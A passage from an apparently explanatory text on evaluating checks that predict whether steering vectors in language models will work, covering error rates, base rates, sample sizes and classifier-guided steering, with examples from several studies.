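Users would also need to know how common failures are among their own vectors. If 60 of the 100 were broken, a check with the same two error rates would still leave about 29% of the vectors that passed broken. The developers should fix the cut-off in advance, state what counts as working, and test the check on behaviours and models they did not use to design it. They also need enough broken vectors to test on. If they had only 20 and the check caught 15, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 53% to 89%.

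Braun and colleagues report correlations, which do not give these error rates. Fan and colleagues come closer with a classifier that uses the first few tokens of a steered text to predict whether the attempt will succeed. It recognised 68% to 77% of attempts that were too weak, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful attempts for weak ones. Suppose a check on 100 vectors caught 70% of the 20 broken ones and wrongly rejected 30% of the 80 good ones. The failure rate would fall from 20% to about 10%, but the company would lose 24 working vectors. Fan and colleagues made better use of the classifier by using it to decide which strengths to try first. A wrong prediction then adds some computing time, but the user keeps the vector.

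A prediction can also help decide when to steer. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026), steering corrected some wrong answers to reasoning problems but spoiled some right ones. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict whether the model would fail without steering, and steered only when it predicted failure. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the classifier had an AUC of 0.83. A lower cut-off for predicting failure means steering on more of the problems the model would otherwise get wrong, but also on more of those it would get right, which puts more right answers at risk.
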